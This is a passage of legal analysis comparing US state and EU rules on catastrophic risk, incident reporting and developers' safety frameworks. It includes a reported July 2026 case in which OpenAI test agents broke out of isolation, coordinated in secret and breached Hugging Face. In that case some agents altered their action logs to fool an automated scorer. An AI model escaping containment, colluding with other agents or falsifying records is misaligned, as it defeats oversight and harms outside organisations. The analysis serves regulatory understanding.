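The first exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The risk does not count if a model repeats a recipe from a chemistry textbook, but if it combines hints from forty papers into one working plan, the developer would struggle to show that the plan was already public in a similar form. Showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer is not enough for the exclusion, because that chatbot also runs on a foundation model.

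The second exclusion is for lawful activity of the federal government. It would not cover a state police force or a foreign army.

The third exclusion matters most for the unit of assessment. It covers harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If a criminal asks the coding agent to tidy up a spreadsheet of targets and then attacks them with conventional malware, the exclusion probably applies because the model's part was trivial. It would not apply if the agent had found the security flaw that the malware exploited.

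The main definition already requires the developer's activities to contribute materially to the harm, so this exclusion may add little, although it concerns the model's own contribution. The exclusion also helps show that the definition covers some harms from combined software, since legislators would hardly have needed it if none were covered. A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk merely because its model would need someone else's tools to cause harm.

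The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the exclusions for public information and federal activity among the changes that narrowed SB 53 in response to opponents.

### Assessment and reporting without liability

The definition determines which risks a developer has to assess and which incidents it has to report. It does not make the developer liable for the harm. The main penalties in all three states are for failing to publish or send required documents, making misleading statements, failing to report incidents or failing to follow the developer's own framework. Illinois also penalizes developers for skipping the yearly audit.

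Under these laws, a large developer might therefore owe no penalty after its model killed 60 people if it had followed its framework and reported on time, yet could owe one for a late document even if its model had never harmed anyone. The California and New York legislatures found that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but no operative section of either law imposes a general duty of care.

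Victims would have to sue under other law. New York and Illinois expressly give them no right to sue for violations of the Acts, and only the attorney general can seek California's civil penalty. All three laws preserve existing remedies, so victims could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. They might use the developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence of carelessness, but would still have to prove that the carelessness caused their injury.

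The amended text of New York's law from the New York State Senate provides that nothing prevents a large frontier developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. The other factor could presumably be another company's model. The provision does not specify when this argument should succeed, and it does not excuse the developer from reporting. California's and Illinois' laws have no equivalent.

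### Critical safety incidents and deadlines

A critical safety incident is any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

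Only the second event requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. One injury is enough for the first and third, and the fourth requires no harm. A theft of weights that has not yet injured anyone is therefore not reportable under the first. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 counted the theft alone as an incident, and also a loss of control that caused only property damage.

| State | Deadline | When the time starts | Who receives the report |
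|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident | The Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to believe so reasonably | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | 72 hours | When the developer learns enough to believe reasonably that an incident has occurred | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |

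All three states require developers to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. A state can also designate a federal reporting rule that developers may follow instead. Illinois allows this only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

The start of the reporting period matters when several companies' models are involved. Suppose a developer sees on 1 March that its agent exchanged messages with the agents behind a deadly attack, but confirms only on 20 March that its own agent contributed. In New York and Illinois, the messages might be enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, making the report due on 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 March and has until 4 April to report it.

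The report can be short. It includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened. None of the laws requires the developer to name other models that took part, though omitting them might make the statement misleading.

### New York's original test of "critical harm"

Before the 2026 amendments, New York's RAISE Act used a different definition. The table compares the 2025 text from the New York State Senate with the current law.

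| | Critical harm (2025) | Catastrophic risk (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it |
| Separate incidents | No single-incident limit | Must be a single incident |
| Link to the developer | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by its use, storage or release of a frontier model | Its activities "materially contribute" |
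| Model that commits the crime | "An artificial intelligence model" | "A frontier model" |
| Crimes without human involvement | Any in the penal law requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding one | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Evading control | No separate category | A separate category |

The 2025 Act also had a test for harm by an "intervening human actor", such as a customer who used a model's advice to make a weapon. Such harm counted only if it met three conditions. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in bringing it about. The person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. The harm also had to be something that a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced.

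The second condition, the "probable consequence" test, was hard to meet. Almost no chatbot customers try to build a weapon, so a developer could argue that any particular attack was foreseeable but not probable. An earlier draft from the New York State Senate had required only that the developer make it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum described the "probable consequence" test as narrower than California's standard. That is correct for human misuse, but the test did not apply when a model acted without human involvement.

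The amendments broadened the law by removing the special test for human misuse, halving the casualty threshold and adding a category for models that evade control. They also narrowed it by shortening the list of crimes, limiting the harm to a single incident and requiring that a frontier model itself act.

The amendments also changed the consequences by dropping the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the original bill, noted that the attorney general could have sought penalties for inadequate precautions before any critical harm occurred. The original Act also required developers to report the theft of a model's weights when the theft gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, even if nobody was hurt.

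### How courts might read "materially contribute"

A court might have to interpret the phrase if, for example, an attorney general sought a penalty from a large developer that had not reported an incident. None of the statutes defines it or tells courts to borrow from tort law, the body of law on civil claims for injury. Courts may well turn to tort law anyway, because it has long dealt with harms that have several causes. However, it is an inference that tort rules would apply to these statutes, and no court has confirmed it.

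The basic test for causation in tort law is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, each person who started a fire could avoid liability under this test by blaming the other. Courts commonly avoid this result by asking whether each fire was a *substantial factor* in the loss. Conduct can also be one of several concurrent causes, which combine to produce harm that none would have produced alone. Another cause doesn't excuse a defendant whose own contribution was significant.

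Under this approach, a model would materially contribute to a harm if its part in it was more than trivial. New York's legislators dropped the phrase "substantial factor" in 2026, which might suggest they wanted a test that was easier to meet. This is weak evidence because they were adopting California's wording and may not have considered the difference.

Tort law also distinguishes harm that a court can divide among those who caused it from harm that it cannot. If two factories each poison a different field, each has caused only its own damage. If their chemicals react in a river and kill all the fish, each may be responsible for the whole loss. The distinction matters under the state laws because the developer's activities must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, not just to an incident that harmed that many in total.

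A later act by someone else sometimes breaks the chain of causation, usually if the act was independent and hard to foresee. It is unclear whether courts would treat another AI agent's decision like a human's intervening act or like a machine failure.

In the five cases below, no human supervises the models, and they are all frontier models unless stated otherwise.

### One model and 60 deaths

The coding agent breaks into a water company's control system and changes the amount of chlorine, killing 60 people. This is a catastrophic risk that has materialised. One frontier model carried out a cyberattack without supervision and killed more than 50 people in one incident, and such attacks on infrastructure are foreseeable.

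The water company's weak passwords may also have contributed, but the agent's part is still material. The developer must report the incident, and must do so within 24 hours if it discovers that the water still poses an imminent risk to people. If exactly 50 people had died and nobody else had been seriously hurt, the harm would have been just below the threshold.

### Two developers and 30 deaths each

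In a coordinated attack on a city, company A's model cuts the power at one hospital and 30 patients die. Company B's model does the same at a second hospital, where another 30 die.

If the two attacks were independent, each model contributed to only 30 deaths, so neither probably meets the threshold. If A's model disabled the city's main supply and B's disabled every backup generator, all 60 deaths required both actions. Each model would then have materially contributed to all 60 deaths and would meet the threshold.

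The outcome would be doubtful if the models planned together but attacked separately. Tort law can hold people who pursue a common plan responsible for all the resulting harm, and a prosecutor might argue by analogy that each model contributed to the whole attack. But the companies had no common plan, and courts have little reason to treat them as partners just because their models coordinated.

How the deaths are divided matters less when a developer assesses a model before release. A model that can kill 30 people by cutting one hospital's power could probably kill more than 50 at a larger hospital, so its developer should treat that ability as a possible catastrophic risk. After the attack, each company might have to report it however the deaths are divided, because a loss of control that causes even one death is a critical safety incident.

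### Five developers and $1.5 billion

Five agents, each built on a different developer's model, attack a payment company. The first finds a flaw, the second writes code to exploit it, the third steals passwords, the fourth spreads the code and the fifth destroys the backups. The attack causes $1.5 billion in property damage.

If the attack needed all five steps to succeed, each developer's model contributed to the whole loss, and all five developers meet the $1 billion threshold, even though an equal share would be only $300 million. If each agent instead destroyed a separate $300 million database without help from the others, probably none of the developers would meet the threshold.

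If the payment company had poor backups and would have lost everything even without the fifth agent, a strict reading would exclude the fifth developer because its model did not change the outcome. The substantial-factor approach might still include that developer if its agent destroyed backups that the other four agents would otherwise have destroyed. It would not include a developer whose agent had no real effect on the loss.

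The first agent only found a flaw, which may not be a cyberattack. Its developer could still be covered because the incident must involve "a frontier model" doing something on the list, and the wording does not clearly require that model to be the one the developer deployed. The second, third or fourth agent could satisfy that condition. A defence lawyer would reply that "a frontier model" naturally refers to the deployed model, but that reading would leave several developers uncovered whenever their models divided up the work.

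Each developer may see only its own agent's actions and not know whether the total loss exceeded $1 billion. A developer with enough evidence for a reasonable belief should report in New York and Illinois without waiting to establish everyone's share.

### Two hundred thefts of $10 million

One model could steal $10 million from each of 200 companies over six months. The total would be $2 billion, but each theft would be 1% of the $1 billion threshold. If the thefts count as separate incidents, none of them represents a catastrophic risk.

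The drafting history strongly supports that result. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the Legislature kept only "single incident". Two hundred thefts by the same model over six months could easily have qualified under the words it removed.

Even with many victims, a court could still reasonably find a single incident if, for example, the model used one flaw in shared banking software to empty all 200 accounts in one night. Courts often face a similar question in insurance disputes, where they have to decide whether many losses make up one "occurrence", and many look at whether the losses had one cause. An incident would have to include at least 101 of the thefts to exceed $1 billion.

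Separate thefts may not be reportable in any of the three states, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer would have to report if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its monitoring, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's 2025 definition did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so the $2 billion in thefts could have counted together as critical harm.

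### A covered model directs an uncovered one

A frontier model plans an attack on a chemical plant and gives instructions to a small model trained with 10^24 operations. The small model breaks into the plant's controls and causes an explosion that kills 80 people.

The case probably falls within the definition. The developer of the frontier model could argue that the small model did the listed act, but this argument is weak because the definition treats the frontier model's conduct as if a human had committed it. A human who orders a killing can be guilty of murder even if someone else carries it out, so directing the attack should count too. The small model is "other software", but the exclusion for combined software does not apply because the frontier model contributed materially.

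The answer is less certain if the frontier model only wrote a general hacking guide that the small model later followed. The guide might have contributed to the deaths, but writing it would not clearly amount to a cyberattack or murder. New York's 2025 Act would have covered this case more easily, because under that Act any AI model could commit the crime and the frontier model needed only to have "materially enabled" the harm.

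The small model's developer does not have to file an incident report if it has never trained a frontier model. If it is a frontier developer, it can voluntarily report the small model's role in California or Illinois. California's whistleblower chapter is broader than the rest of SB 53 because its definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model. Safety staff at a frontier developer in California could therefore be legally protected if they warned the attorney general about the small model, even though the company had no duty to assess it.

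## How developers' published documents define the unit

Under both the state laws and the Code, what a developer assesses depends partly on documents it writes itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a compliance document and a separate voluntary safety policy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has written an example framework for an imaginary developer.

These documents treat tools as part of the assessment more clearly than the state laws do. They say much less about groups of agents.

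### Compliance documents and voluntary policies

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The document is the framework that SB 53 requires in California, but in the EU it is only the public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the Code.

OpenAI's older, voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires safeguards before deployment for models at its "High" capability level, and during development for those at its "Critical" level. It does not depend on the legal compute thresholds, so it can cover a model below SB 53's threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting this policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite could affect the compliance document, because that document refers readers to the voluntary policy for details of how OpenAI governs deployment.

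Anthropic divides its documents in the same way. In December 2025, it said it would use its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The compliance framework sets tiers for evaluating the capabilities of Anthropic's "frontier models". The July 2026 version of the voluntary policy uses a more unusual unit.

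The states' penalties for violating a framework would probably not apply if Anthropic missed a deadline that appeared only in its voluntary policy. But a misleading statement about catastrophic risk in either document could still break the law.

The companies' policies are not independent readings of the laws. Anthropic published the first one in 2023 and 11 other companies followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which describes these policies as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act. Where a company's policy matches a law, the legislators may have been following the company.

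### One model or every released model

OpenAI's compliance document covers frontier models under SB 53 and general-purpose models with systemic risk under the AI Act. OpenAI assesses each covered model before deployment and may reassess it at any time. It records the results in a Model Report, which it also treats as its transparency report for California.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a Risk Report on the company's "models and actions" as of a particular date. Each report must cover every model that Anthropic has publicly deployed by then, but Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together if it can justify the grouping. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

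This is close to the regular company-wide disclosure that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. Their example is a pair of models, a capable agent and a weaker model with dangerous biological knowledge. If Anthropic had released both, one report would cover them, but it would not have to include an analysis of what the two could do together.

The companies also draw different limits around internal use. OpenAI includes internally deployed models "in some cases", and only for risks that result from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". SB 53 treats such circumvention as one part of the risk from internal use. If an employee used an unreleased model to help design a pathogen, the case would seem to fall outside OpenAI's stated scope, because the model would not have circumvented oversight. OpenAI's staff screening and monitoring might still catch the employee.

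Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model if its risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier Risk Report. They always cover a model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. They could omit a heavily used internal model that is only slightly riskier than its predecessor.

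Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model's risks significantly exceed those the company has already publicly analysed. If Anthropic started using the model on 1 March and reached that conclusion on 20 March, the analysis would be due by 19 April. The policy sets no deadline for reaching the conclusion.

### Triggers for a new assessment

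Some developers have measured change by *effective compute*, which adjusts training compute for improvements in training methods. In an example from Anthropic's policy, training with three times as much compute and methods three times as efficient increases effective compute ninefold.

Anthropic formerly ran its full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) proposes lighter tests at every doubling. Over a ninefold increase, METR's rule would lead to three rounds of lighter tests, at two, four and eight times the starting point, while Anthropic's old rule would have led to one full round, at four times.

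Under its current rules, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not its models have changed. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of any newly deployed model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The timing rules contain no compute multiple, and Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

OpenAI doesn't give a compute multiple either. It may run lighter tests "from time to time", for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. The Code requires signatories to set out trigger points in their frameworks, so OpenAI's full framework may be more specific than the public summary.

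For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the Model Report. Under the Code, a signatory can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed. OpenAI's grounds for skipping mention only capabilities and require only that these have not "materially" changed, a difference that matters for the unit of assessment.

Access to tools is an affordance. Under OpenAI's wording, the company could skip the six-month update for a model that had gained a command line since its last report, if the model's capabilities were materially the same. OpenAI must separately update the report when the justification for accepting a risk no longer holds, and new tools could trigger that duty. But its examples include integrations "into OpenAI's systems", whereas the Code's example covers integration into any system. If a security firm built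 a much stronger hacking agent on an OpenAI model, only OpenAI's broader reference to changes in the model's "use" could cover it. As a signatory, OpenAI is still committed to everything the Code requires, including anything its summary omits.

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it decides that a modification is substantial enough to require a new transparency report. OpenAI's framework sets no separate test for this. The closest passage is its rule for updating Model Reports, but that rule covers only models subject to the AI Act. OpenAI may intend one test to serve both laws, since it treats the two reports as the same document, but California's attorney general could reasonably object that OpenAI has not explained its method.

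METR's example is stricter about changes to a model's tools and uses. Its imaginary developer runs lighter tests before it gives a model new tools, lets new teams use it or relies on it for significant internal operations. The developer repeats the full assessment whenever the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances change materially, and at least every six months for its most capable models, subject to the Code's exceptions. METR also follows the Commission's Guidelines in treating everything developed from one pre-training run as the same model.

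In the earlier example, a developer gave an existing model access to a command line and the web in June. These rules would treat that change very differently. METR's developer would test the model before making the change. OpenAI would update its report if the integration materially increased the risk. Anthropic's voluntary policy would not clearly require anything until the next Risk Report, because its trigger between reports applies to deploying a more capable model. Anthropic would still have to reassess the model under the Code if the new tools undermined its justification for accepting the risk.

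### Tools, access and safeguards

OpenAI includes tools in its definitions of the most dangerous capabilities. The top cyber tier includes a "tool-augmented model" that can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The top biological tier includes a model that can, when connected to laboratory equipment, complete the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat. To rule out either tier, OpenAI would have to test the model with tools or estimate what they would add.

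OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound, since better scaffolding might reveal more. This is a sensible way to account for future systems, but the framework does not specify which tools testers will use or how long a model may run. A reader could not tell whether OpenAI would give a coding agent 30 minutes or 12 hours to break into a practice network. In the earlier invented example, that choice changed the model's result from 38% to 58%.

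OpenAI favours assessing harmful manipulation in the system after release, and considers monitoring better suited to influence campaigns than "model evaluations before deployment". This is reasonable because the effect of a campaign depends on accounts, audiences and timing that a laboratory test can't easily reproduce. But the Code requires every signatory to analyse four risks before release, including manipulation. OpenAI appears to fall short of this, since it states that it currently estimates probability and severity for the other three and that its approach to manipulation is at an early stage.

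One of Anthropic's risk thresholds, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, depends on what a system can do, whether people rely heavily on it, and whether it has "extensive access to sensitive assets". The same model could therefore cross the threshold inside an AI company and remain below it in a customer-service chat. Under the Code, by contrast, a signatory normally defines its tiers by the model's capabilities and considers access elsewhere in the assessment.

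Some safeguards also exist only in the system. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that xAI protected Grok 4 with filters against biological and chemical misuse and with standing instructions against radiological and nuclear weapons development. An evaluator who tested only the trained network could not tell whether those protections worked.

### Tests with several agents

OpenAI's compliance document does not mention any test with several agents, but its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes one in which teams of the company's strongest models attack its own isolated research environment. The models try to get online, break out of their containment or exchange messages with agents they should not be able to reach.

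That tests interaction between agents, but its purpose is to find weaknesses in containment measures such as the virtual machines and network barriers. It could show that agents can open a forbidden channel between them, but not what thirty coding agents might do in a customer's network, where they are allowed to exchange messages. OpenAI began restructuring this environment after the Hugging Face attack, and its May framework does not commit it to continuing these tests.

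In the same post, OpenAI describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. At each stage, it considers whether the safeguards together are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". This review assesses a system, and its result can change even if the network does not. The post's account of internal use goes further than the compliance document's.

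Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems a developer uses internally might manipulate how their successors are trained, or the evidence used to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for such behaviour. Its Risk Reports must include evaluations for each model they cover, but the policy does not require a joint test of the old model and the new one.

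In an earlier version of the example framework, which METR dated August 2025, the imaginary developer does consider whether a model might collude or conflict with other AI systems, and which systems it can interact with. It does so when selecting risks beyond the four that the Code specifies, which is close to the narrow reading of the Code. METR adds a more practical measure for models capable of sabotage, which is that the developer should monitor any outside tools that such a model might misuse, "including other models".

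| | OpenAI's compliance framework | Anthropic's voluntary policy | METR's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main unit | Each covered model | All publicly deployed models on one date | Each model, with everything developed from the same pre-training run |
| Internal use | "In some cases", for risks from evading oversight | Models with significantly greater risks than those already reported | Tests before significant internal operations |
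| Regular review | Decision on updating every six months, for the most capable models | Risk Report every three to six months | Full assessment every six months, for the most capable models |
| Other triggers | The justification for accepting a risk is materially undermined | Public deployment of a significantly more capable model, or discovery of a significantly riskier internal one | Each doubling of effective compute, new tools, further post-training, or a material change |
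| Tools and access | In the top cyber and biological tiers | In the threshold for high-stakes settings | New tools trigger lighter tests |
| Several agents | No test mentioned | No joint test required | Considered when selecting risks, in the August 2025 version |

### Evidence of practice

A framework is good evidence of what a company has committed to do, but it does not prove that anyone ran the tests. The Model Reports that signatories send to the AI Office would show more, but the public sees at most summaries of them. A company may also do more than it promises, as OpenAI's tests with teams of models suggest.

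METR's document shows only how one expert organisation thinks a developer might comply. METR warns that the example may not fully comply with the Code and says it does not consider the example state of the art. The document marks which passages come from EU rules, from SB 53 or from neither, so a developer that copies a passage can see whether it is based on law.

Anthropic's policy includes some checks on the company's conduct. The company must share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who could notice if a report did not match the work they had seen. About once a year, an outside reviewer must check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report itself only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, requests it, or if the report has significant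 redactions and covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research.

Regulators can request unpublished information, as the AI Office did in August 2026. But neither those requests nor Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI has settled whether a developer may leave affordances out of its six-month check or limit its internal assessments to evasion of oversight. OpenAI may revise the relevant passages of its framework itself, since it has committed to reviewing the framework within 12 months of SB 53 taking effect (by 1 January 2027).

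## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack under each law

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability. The case is difficult for all four laws because many copies of more than one model acted together, outside any product. Nobody has reported a death, an injury, or losses close to $1 billion.

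### What happened

On 8 July, OpenAI began a set of hacking exercises with tens of thousands of agents that it had meant to isolate from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The 700 that joined the attack seemed mainly to be looking for clues about how OpenAI scored the exercises. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments, and METR concluded that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

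The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attackers gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face had already told law enforcement when it announced the intrusion on 16 July, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved and made this public the next day.

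METR took no payment for its investigation, but it worked from records that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI could redact METR's findings. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the models' status.

### Which models took part

OpenAI names two models in the attack: an internal research model, which did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells and which played a smaller part. OpenAI had reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for the exercises. The attack therefore involved more than one model and many copies of each.

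In July OpenAI called the research model "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but in August the company described it as a prototype that it never intended to release. Under the Code, a model awaiting launch would soon have needed a full assessment, whereas a prototype that is never released might never need one.

It is also unclear whether the research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack and GPT-5.6 Sol were separate models under the Guidelines, which treat models from the same pre-training run as one model. The prototype was "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not establish whether they shared a run. If they did, the prototype was legally an internal version of a model already on sale. OpenAI seems to use a different test. It calls another internal model, which attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July,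 distinct from its relative Astra because the two had different post-training.

### Whether the AI Act applied to a test

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think this exemption means the Act does not apply to the incident.

The Commission partly disagrees. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, took a similar view in Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). Four members of the European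 Parliament quoted in the same article, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, believe the law does not cover testing and want to close the gap.

The Commission's reading makes practical sense, since a model in testing may have fewer safeguards than the one on sale, but it is harder to find support for it in the Act's text. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing an AI system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not fit that definition well. The Commission also sometimes treats ordinary internal use as placing a model on the market, but this was not ordinary internal use.

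The argument about GPT-5.6 Sol is much simpler. If OpenAI was already selling it in the EU, a test in July did not take place "before" it went on the market, and removing safeguards produced another version of the same model. The Commission could rely on that model's part in the attack even if it lost the argument about the prototype.

### The serious-incident duty in the EU

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

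- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The duty thus falls on the model's provider, but an event in a system triggers it. The agents were systems because each combined a model with tools. A break-in at a software company fits most naturally under serious harm to property, though exposure of personal data might also breach fundamental-rights obligations. The harm does not have to reach a minimum sum of money, but it must be "serious", and OpenAI describes the internal data its agents accessed as limited.

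Commitment 9 of the Code is more specific and sets deadlines for an initial report, counted from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. The report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (which expressly includes cyberattacks), ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

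The attack fits the five-day category, so OpenAI's initial report was due by 25 July. On 31 July, Commission officials said OpenAI had informed them before disclosing the attack publicly (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). That would have been in time, but the officials did not say whether OpenAI had sent a formal report with the contents the Code requires. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the attack was reportable under the Act, but they warn that future incidents may not be.

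OpenAI's handling of two other incidents shows how uncertain the reporting threshold is. The Commission confirmed that it had received a formal report from OpenAI about a German wiki for developers, on which 3,103 agents made 14,666 edits between May and July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI did not formally report a security incident known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

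Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could deal with providers only informally until 2 August. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations. According to Constantin, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Its questions to leading developers include whether their models can break out of the environments they run in. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq.

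### Whether anyone had to assess groups of agents first

The Code probably required no assessment of the prototype before the test, unless the prototype was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to analyse how people might lose control of GPT-5.6 Sol, but no provision expressly required it to test hundreds of copies together.

OpenAI would still have struggled to justify ignoring interaction. It had trained the research model partly for collaboration between agents. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages, and an internal team noticed some of this activity by the end of the month. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert found agents communicating during another hacking evaluation, but the staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. OpenAI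 acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the messages' significance at the time.

If the agents in May and June ran on GPT-5.6 Sol or something similar, these near misses may have required OpenAI to reassess GPT-5.6 Sol under the Code before the attack.

OpenAI also concludes that its product safeguards would have detected the attack. If so, an assessment of the finished product could have missed the danger, because the agents were running in a research environment without those safeguards.

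### California: in force, but possibly not triggered

California's SB 53 applied in July. It covers risk from developing a frontier model and has no exemption for testing. OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, but the two are of similar scale, so both probably qualify as frontier models if GPT-5.6 Sol does.

The law did not require OpenAI to test groups of agents. Its framework had to provide for a risk review before the company used the research model "extensively" internally. Few employees used the model, but they could run very large numbers of agents on it. A regulator might reasonably consider the number of agents, but the statute does not settle whether it counts towards extensive use.

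The attack was probably not a "critical safety incident". The clauses on stolen model weights and loss of control do not apply because they require an injury, and nobody was hurt. The clause on catastrophic risk does not apply either, because the damage seems to have been far too small.

The remaining clause covers a model that deceives its developer. METR found that agents had altered the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. They seem to have been trying to fool the automated scorer. A prosecutor could argue that the scorer and its records were part of OpenAI's monitoring, and that agents able to coordinate a real attack showed materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test is different from evading oversight. The exception for evaluations would not help OpenAI much, because it covers only tests designed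 to produce deception, and this one measured hacking.

If that clause applied and OpenAI discovered the deception on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. No public record shows that OpenAI filed one with the Office of Emergency Services, but the law keeps such reports confidential.

Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so it does not depend on 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant and alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also wants a court order changing OpenAI's business practices. OpenAI replied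 that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times. If a court agreed, its finding could also matter under SB 53, which covers only foreseeable catastrophic risks.

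OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes a proposal to require monitoring of frontier models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That requirement would cover an attack like this one, whatever the cost of the damage, but it would still refer to models rather than groups of agents.

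### New York and Illinois: not yet in force

If the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 had been in force, the same doubt about deception would have arisen, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

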